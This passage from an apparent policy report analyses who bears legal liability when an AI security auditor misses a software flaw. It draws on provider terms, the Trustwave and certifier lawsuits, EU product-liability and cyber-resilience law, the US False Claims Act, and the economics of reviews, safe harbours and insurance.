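The company would start with its contract with the auditor's provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an example. Anthropic supplies its services and outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate, complete or error-free. The customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. Neither side can claim for indirect losses or for lost profits, business or data, and each side's liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

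If the electricity company had paid €10,000 in that time, it could recover at most €10,000 of its €1.5 million, and only after showing that Anthropic had broken some duty. The cap also covers negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against lawsuits over intellectual property.

OpenAI's business terms, as quoted by the online terms archive ConductAtlas, exclude all liability for beta services. VibeGuard, a small vendor that sells AI audits of AI-written software, similarly tells customers that it does not claim to find every vulnerability and does not certify anything.

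The company's contract with the software firm probably caps liability too, but suits against software firms are becoming more common. An insurer that pays a client's loss can usually take over the client's claim against whoever caused it, a right called subrogation. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court revived a case of this kind over a 2020 ransomware attack on the software company Blackbaud (Romero 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court revives insurer claims in Blackbaud ransomware case*). The insurers want to recover $2.1 million they paid out for 97 clients, according to Law360's *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals A New Era For Cyberinsurance*. A lawyer quoted in Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* thinks vendors may respond by limiting their liability further.

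### The suits against Trustwave

The American security firm Trustwave assessed companies under the payment-card standard, and clients, banks and insurers have sued it after breaches. These lawsuits are the closest precedent for a dispute over a clean AI report.

The longest concerns the breach at Heartland, which Trustwave had found compliant in April 2008. Two insurers paid Heartland $30 million and in 2018 demanded the money from Trustwave. A court dismissed their claims for negligence and breach of contract in 2019 because they had come too late. That left Trustwave's promises to indemnify Heartland, meaning to cover what Heartland owed to others, if Trustwave broke its warranties. In March 2024 the Delaware Superior Court (2024) refused to decide those claims without a trial. Its opinion shows how much stands between a missed flaw and a payment:

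- **Scope.** The intruders entered through a payroll program that Trustwave's scans had left out, because it was supposed to be separate from the payment network. The insurers' expert said Trustwave should have noticed the connections between the two. But the industry's scanning rules gave the client final responsibility for the scope.
- **Causation.** A Trustwave employee testified that a scan "may or may not catch" a flaw of this type, so including the payroll program might have made no difference.
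- **The client's own conduct.** Heartland had detected the intrusion within two days, but apparently told Trustwave only that it had found a vulnerability, not that anyone had used it.
- **Evidence.** Trustwave had discarded its working papers by the time the insurers wrote. The court declined to hold this against it, since an earlier round of litigation was over and nothing suggested bad faith.
- **The cap.** One contract limited Trustwave's liability to its fees, which the insurers put at about $80,000, or 0.3% of their claim. The court held that this cap was enforceable if it applied to the indemnity, which was unclear.

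The judge compared Trustwave with home inspectors and fire-alarm companies, reasoning that a firm that sells security services does not necessarily become "a de facto insurer for its clients". If it did, it would have to raise its prices dramatically or risk bankruptcy after one mistake. The same argument would protect the provider of a cheap AI scan. However, the judge rejected Trustwave's argument that its disclaimers freed it from all liability. Trustwave had promised "professional and workmanlike" service, and a notice that no system is perfectly secure did not cancel that promise. Anthropic's terms contain no such promise about the quality of an audit.

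So 16 years after the assessment, no court had decided whether Trustwave did it carelessly.

Most of the other claimants did no better. Banks that had lost money in the Target breach sued Target and Trustwave, then dropped the case, as eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* reports. Trustwave's chief executive said the company had neither monitored Target's network nor processed its card data, but did not say whether it had audited Target. The casino operator Affinity Gaming accused Trustwave of botching the investigation of a 2013 breach. In 2016 a judge dismissed Affinity's negligence claims but let its contract and fraud claims continue. According to Stein Mitchell's *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*, he accepted that Trustwave's professed expertise might have created a special relationship with its client. An AI company that advertises its auditor's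 expertise could face the same argument.

### People who relied on the certificate without a contract

The Target banks had no contract with Trustwave, and American courts have long been wary of claims like theirs. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet, which showed a net worth of about $1 million when the firm was insolvent. They gave the firm 32 signed copies, knowing it would show them to lenders but not which lenders. Ultramares lent the firm money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected its negligence claim, because a moment's carelessness could otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indefinite time to an indeterminate class". He let the fraud claim go to a new trial, because accountants who certify a balance sheet without genuinely believing it may be committing fraud.

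Many American states now follow a somewhat more generous rule, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business can owe compensation to people outside the contract if four conditions hold:

1. The professional failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information.
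2. The claimant belongs to a limited group that the professional meant to inform, or knew the client would inform.
3. The claimant relied on the information, and had good reason to.
4. The loss came from the kind of transaction that the professional had in mind.

Suppose a water company had asked for the certificate before it moved its customers' records to the website, and the assessor knew this. If the assessor was careless, the company would have a good claim against it under section 552. A company that merely found the certificate online would not. Anna has no such claim either, because she never saw the certificate and so did not rely on it.

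The AI auditor's provider is harder to hold liable than the assessor. It usually doesn't know who will read a clean report, and it warns in its terms that outputs need checking, so it is hard to argue that relying on the report was justified. That could change if providers started issuing badges for customers to display, because they would then intend outsiders to rely on their verdicts.

### Certifiers when somebody gets hurt

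Courts are more willing to hold a certifier liable for physical harm than for lost money. In January 1963 a fire extinguisher exploded and injured Allen Hempstead, who was helping to put out a fire in an apartment building in Virginia. The extinguisher carried the label of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products for manufacturers. Hempstead had no contract with UL and was not operating the extinguisher, but in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967) the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware let his claim go to trial. The judge relied on another part of the Restatement, section 324A, under which anyone who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect others must take reasonable care. If carelessness increases the risk of physical harm, the injured person can sue. The court ruled that UL would have to pay if Hempstead proved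 it had been careless, but did not decide whether it had been.

A certifier's duty covers only the work it took on. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), a California Court of Appeal case, the family of a man who had repaired small appliances and died with cancer caused by asbestos argued that UL, by certifying the appliances as safe, had undertaken to protect him from asbestos too. UL won because testing appliances for some dangers does not guarantee that they are free of all dangers. AI auditors and assessors therefore have a strong reason to state the scope of their work, and everyone else has a reason to read that statement.

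Europe's largest dispute over a certifier concerned breast implants made by the French company PIP, which secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, which PIP also deceived, had certified PIP's quality system, as EU law required, and women around the world sued the firm. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records, but had to act once it had evidence that something might be wrong. National law would determine whether patients could claim. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim that year, but in 2020 it accepted in another case that a careless certifier could be liable to patients. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Courts thus reached different results on much the same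 inspections.

A manufacturer isn't necessarily liable for its certifier's mistakes. A federal court in New Jersey declined to hold a company liable for an improper certification, in line with most American courts, according to Wilson Elser's *NJ District Court Issues Warning to Product Manufacturers Advertising Regulatory Approval*.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it much simpler for victims of physical harm to claim compensation. Inside Privacy explains that manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The directive counts software as a product, so developers and providers of AI systems are in the same position as makers of physical goods such as kettles, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

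Member states must write the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December, a date the EU recently corrected from 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial later update can bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

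The directive would do little for Anna after the leak. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The thief copied Anna's bill without destroying it. Her €900 loss is purely financial, and the directive covers neither purely financial losses nor invasions of privacy. The electricity company cannot claim its €1.5 million because it is not an individual.

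Suppose instead that the software also controls customers' heating. An attacker uses the same missing check to turn off Anna's heating while she is away in January, and a frozen pipe bursts and floods her flat. The software firm now has to pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable care. It cannot limit what it owes her by contract, or reduce it by blaming the attacker. Courts can order the firm to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as Baird (2026) describes. They can presume this, for example, when the case is so technically complex that the victim would struggle to prove it.

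A clean report is no defence, because liability does not depend on whether the firm was careful. A country may let a firm escape liability if the firm shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An auditor's failure to find a missing ownership check does not show that the defect was undiscoverable, since any competent reviewer might have found it.

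It is less clear whether the directive covers the provider of the AI auditor. The auditor is a product because it is software, but the directive's preamble excludes information, and a report is information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The provider would argue that a wrong report is like wrong advice. Anna could answer that an auditor that fails to report a serious flaw is more like a smoke alarm that fails to go off during a fire. She would also have to show that this failure caused the flood, even though the flaw was in someone else's product. No court has decided the question under the new directive, and the provider seems to have the better argument for now.

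The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) leaves intact other claims under national law, including those based on contract or fault. After the leak, Anna's best claim is against the electricity company under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers both financial loss and distress. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled that a breach does not by itself prove poor security, but that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. The court added that an expert's report is not automatically enough to prove this. A clean AI report would therefore help the company somewhat, and would help more if the company had gone ahead with the manual review.

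| Possible payer | After the leak | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Owes the company what their contract allows | Owes Anna the damage, regardless of fault |
| Electricity company | Owes Anna compensation unless it can prove appropriate security | Owes Anna the damage if it sold the software under its own name, otherwise only if at fault |
| AI auditor's provider | Owes the company a year's fees at most, and Anna probably nothing | Probably nothing, but untested |
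| Assessor | Owes the company what their contract allows, and perhaps others who were meant to rely on the certificate | Perhaps something, if careless, depending on national law |

Most of the €2 million would therefore stay with the electricity company and its customers.

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, regulates the security of products with digital elements, from routers to operating systems. It also covers an online service that a heating controller needs in order to work, but not an ordinary website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including a ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act does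 not compensate victims, but a product that breaks mandatory safety rules can be presumed defective under the directive.

Because the act refers to "known" vulnerabilities, a firm that scans its product thoroughly will have more of them to fix before it can sell. A firm that wanted to avoid this might prefer a weak auditor. The act limits such wilful ignorance by requiring manufacturers to test their products regularly, but it doesn't set a minimum share of vulnerabilities that the tests must find.

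### False security statements to American agencies

The US government has a stronger remedy than most private buyers do. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid owes three times the government's loss plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds.

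In 2024 the consulting firm Guidehouse and its subcontractor Nan McKay paid $11.3 million over a website for rent assistance in New York. They had launched it without completing the required security tests, and the state took it offline within 12 hours because applicants' personal details had appeared on the internet. In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million. It had reported a security score of 104 out of 110, and after a consultant calculated the true score as −142, it took nearly a year to correct the report.

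A supplier that passes on an incorrect clean AI report in good faith would not be liable under this law, but one that ran ten scans and showed the agency only the clean one might well be. The act is therefore more effective against misleading uses of an audit than against missed flaws. An employee who has seen the other nine reports also has a financial reason to come forward.

### How much of the loss an auditor has to bear

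Caps and exclusions also affect how carefully an auditor works. Suppose a thorough human review of an AI auditor's results costs $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 2% to 1%. It saves an average of $50,000 (1% × $5 million), so it is worth doing. The auditor's provider compares its own expected costs:

| What the provider pays after a breach | Yearly cost without the review | Yearly cost with the review | Cheaper choice |
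|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $100,000 | $40,000 + $50,000 = $90,000 | Review |
| Half the loss | $50,000 | $40,000 + $25,000 = $65,000 | No review |
| Its $20,000 fee | $400 | $40,000 + $200 = $40,200 | No review |
| The whole loss, but only if it skipped the review | $100,000 | $40,000 | Review |

The review costs $40,000 and saves $50,000, so a provider that bears a fixed share of the loss will do the review only if that share is above 80%. Under a liability cap like the ones in current contracts, the review saves the provider $200.

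The client can sometimes solve this by helping to pay for the review. If the provider and client each bear half the loss, the review saves each of them $25,000. This leaves the provider $15,000 short of the cost of the review, but the client could pay that amount and still gain $10,000. This works only if the client knows the figures and can check that the review took place. It also fails if much of the loss falls on people outside the contract, like Anna.

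The electricity company also affects the risk of a breach, by choosing the audit's scope, installing repairs and watching for intruders. If the auditor paid for every breach, the company would have less reason to do any of this. Heartland's conduct after it found the intrusion illustrates why a client should keep part of the loss.

### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, an auditor's provider would pay for the harm from every vulnerability within scope that the auditor missed, however careful the provider had been. Victims would not need to understand how the model works. The provider knows more than anyone about what its auditor misses and can do the most to reduce those misses. It would gain from any increase in the share of vulnerabilities the auditor finds, including through improvements that no court would think to require.

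The main objection to making providers pay for misses is that they would report too much. If a line of code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $5 million loss, the expected cost is $500. If investigating it would take $2,000 worth of a developer's time, it would be better to leave the line alone. But a provider that pays for misses and not for developers' time will flag it, along with thousands of others, and the developers will soon stop reading the reports. Charging providers for false alarms as well would help, but somebody would have to count the false alarms.

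Strict liability would also make audits expensive. Even after the review, the provider in the example would have to charge $50,000 a year to cover the remaining risk. Providers could no longer offer scans for a few hundred dollars or free services for open-source projects, although both find many real flaws.

Negligence avoids much of this by making providers pay only if they were careless. American courts often use a test from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. The test requires any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The $40,000 review meets that test, so a provider that skipped it would be negligent. In the table, negligence gives the provider an even stronger reason to do the review than strict liability does, because a careful provider pays nothing after a breach.

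That holds only if victims can prove carelessness, and often they can't. A missed flaw isn't enough proof, because careful auditors miss flaws too. The model may no longer exist by the time of the trial, and another run of the same model might give a different result. If victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, skipping the review would cost the provider an expected $30,000, less than the $40,000 review. The review saves the provider money only if the chance of proof exceeds 40%. That threshold rises to 80% if victims must also show that the review would have caught the flaw, since in this example it would do so only half the time.

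The law could make negligence easier to prove by requiring providers to keep the model, settings and logs of each audit for several years, and by presuming carelessness if they don't. That presumption would reverse the outcome over Trustwave's discarded papers. Miss rates from independent tests could be evidence of what a careful auditor achieves. With these changes, negligence looks like the better rule for auditors, while strict liability remains reasonable for the software's maker, who can fix the flaw and decides when the product goes on sale.

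### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it followed specified practices. Ohio adopted one for data breaches in 2018. A company whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against claims that poor security caused a breach. A similar law for AI audits could protect a company that used a tested auditor, fixed the flaws the auditor found and had a person review the code for access control.

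Under a safe harbour, companies would know in advance what they had to do, and courts would not have to judge each audit from the beginning. Small firms would benefit most, since they can rarely afford a security team or a long trial. A safe harbour could also encourage companies to look for flaws, because a long list of repaired vulnerabilities would not count against them in court.

Firms tend to do what a safe harbour's list requires and stop there, as the record of payment-card assessments suggests. If a clean AI report were enough for legal protection, an electricity company's manager would have a legal reason to cancel the manual review and choose the most lenient approved auditor. A fixed list also goes out of date quickly when models improve every few months. A safe harbour that required a minimum recall on fresh hidden tests would be harder to abuse than one that required only a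 scan, but somebody would have to keep running the tests.

### Insurance and warranties

A provider can also volunteer to pay. In 2014 the American firm WhiteHat Security offered customers of its best website-scanning service a refund and up to $250,000 if an attacker got in through a vulnerability that the service should have found but missed. Such a warranty gives buyers evidence that a miss rate in a brochure does not, because a provider that missed many vulnerabilities would lose money on it. The warranty's value depends heavily on its conditions. If the customer has to prove that the service "should have found" the flaw, the two sides may still end up arguing over who was at fault.

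Insurance can cover larger sums and reach victims who have no contract with the auditor. Insurers have a direct interest in recall, since missed flaws lead to claims and false alarms mostly don't. They could charge less to clients of auditors with good test results. But policies have gaps. Konieczny (2026) reports that an insurer and an IT company settled a case over coverage. The insurer had refused to cover the company after a jury found that the company had made misrepresentations and broken a cybersecurity agreement. A provider that exaggerated its auditor's abilities could be refused cover for the same reason.

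Many clients may suffer losses at once, which is the greatest difficulty for an insurer. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $50 million. If the losses are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a modest reserve is enough. But if all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model for audits, and it always misses a flaw their software shares, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $5 billion in the hundredth. Few insurers could survive that year, even though the average is still $50 million a year.

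Something close to this happened in 2023, when criminals used a single SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Those organisations all shared one program, whereas companies that share an auditor may have different programs with the same type of flaw. An attacker would need more work to exploit them all, though AI could do much of it. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping its total cover for companies audited by any one model, or by charging less to companies that have a different model or a person check the results. To do either, it has to know which model produced each clean report, and many products don't reveal that.
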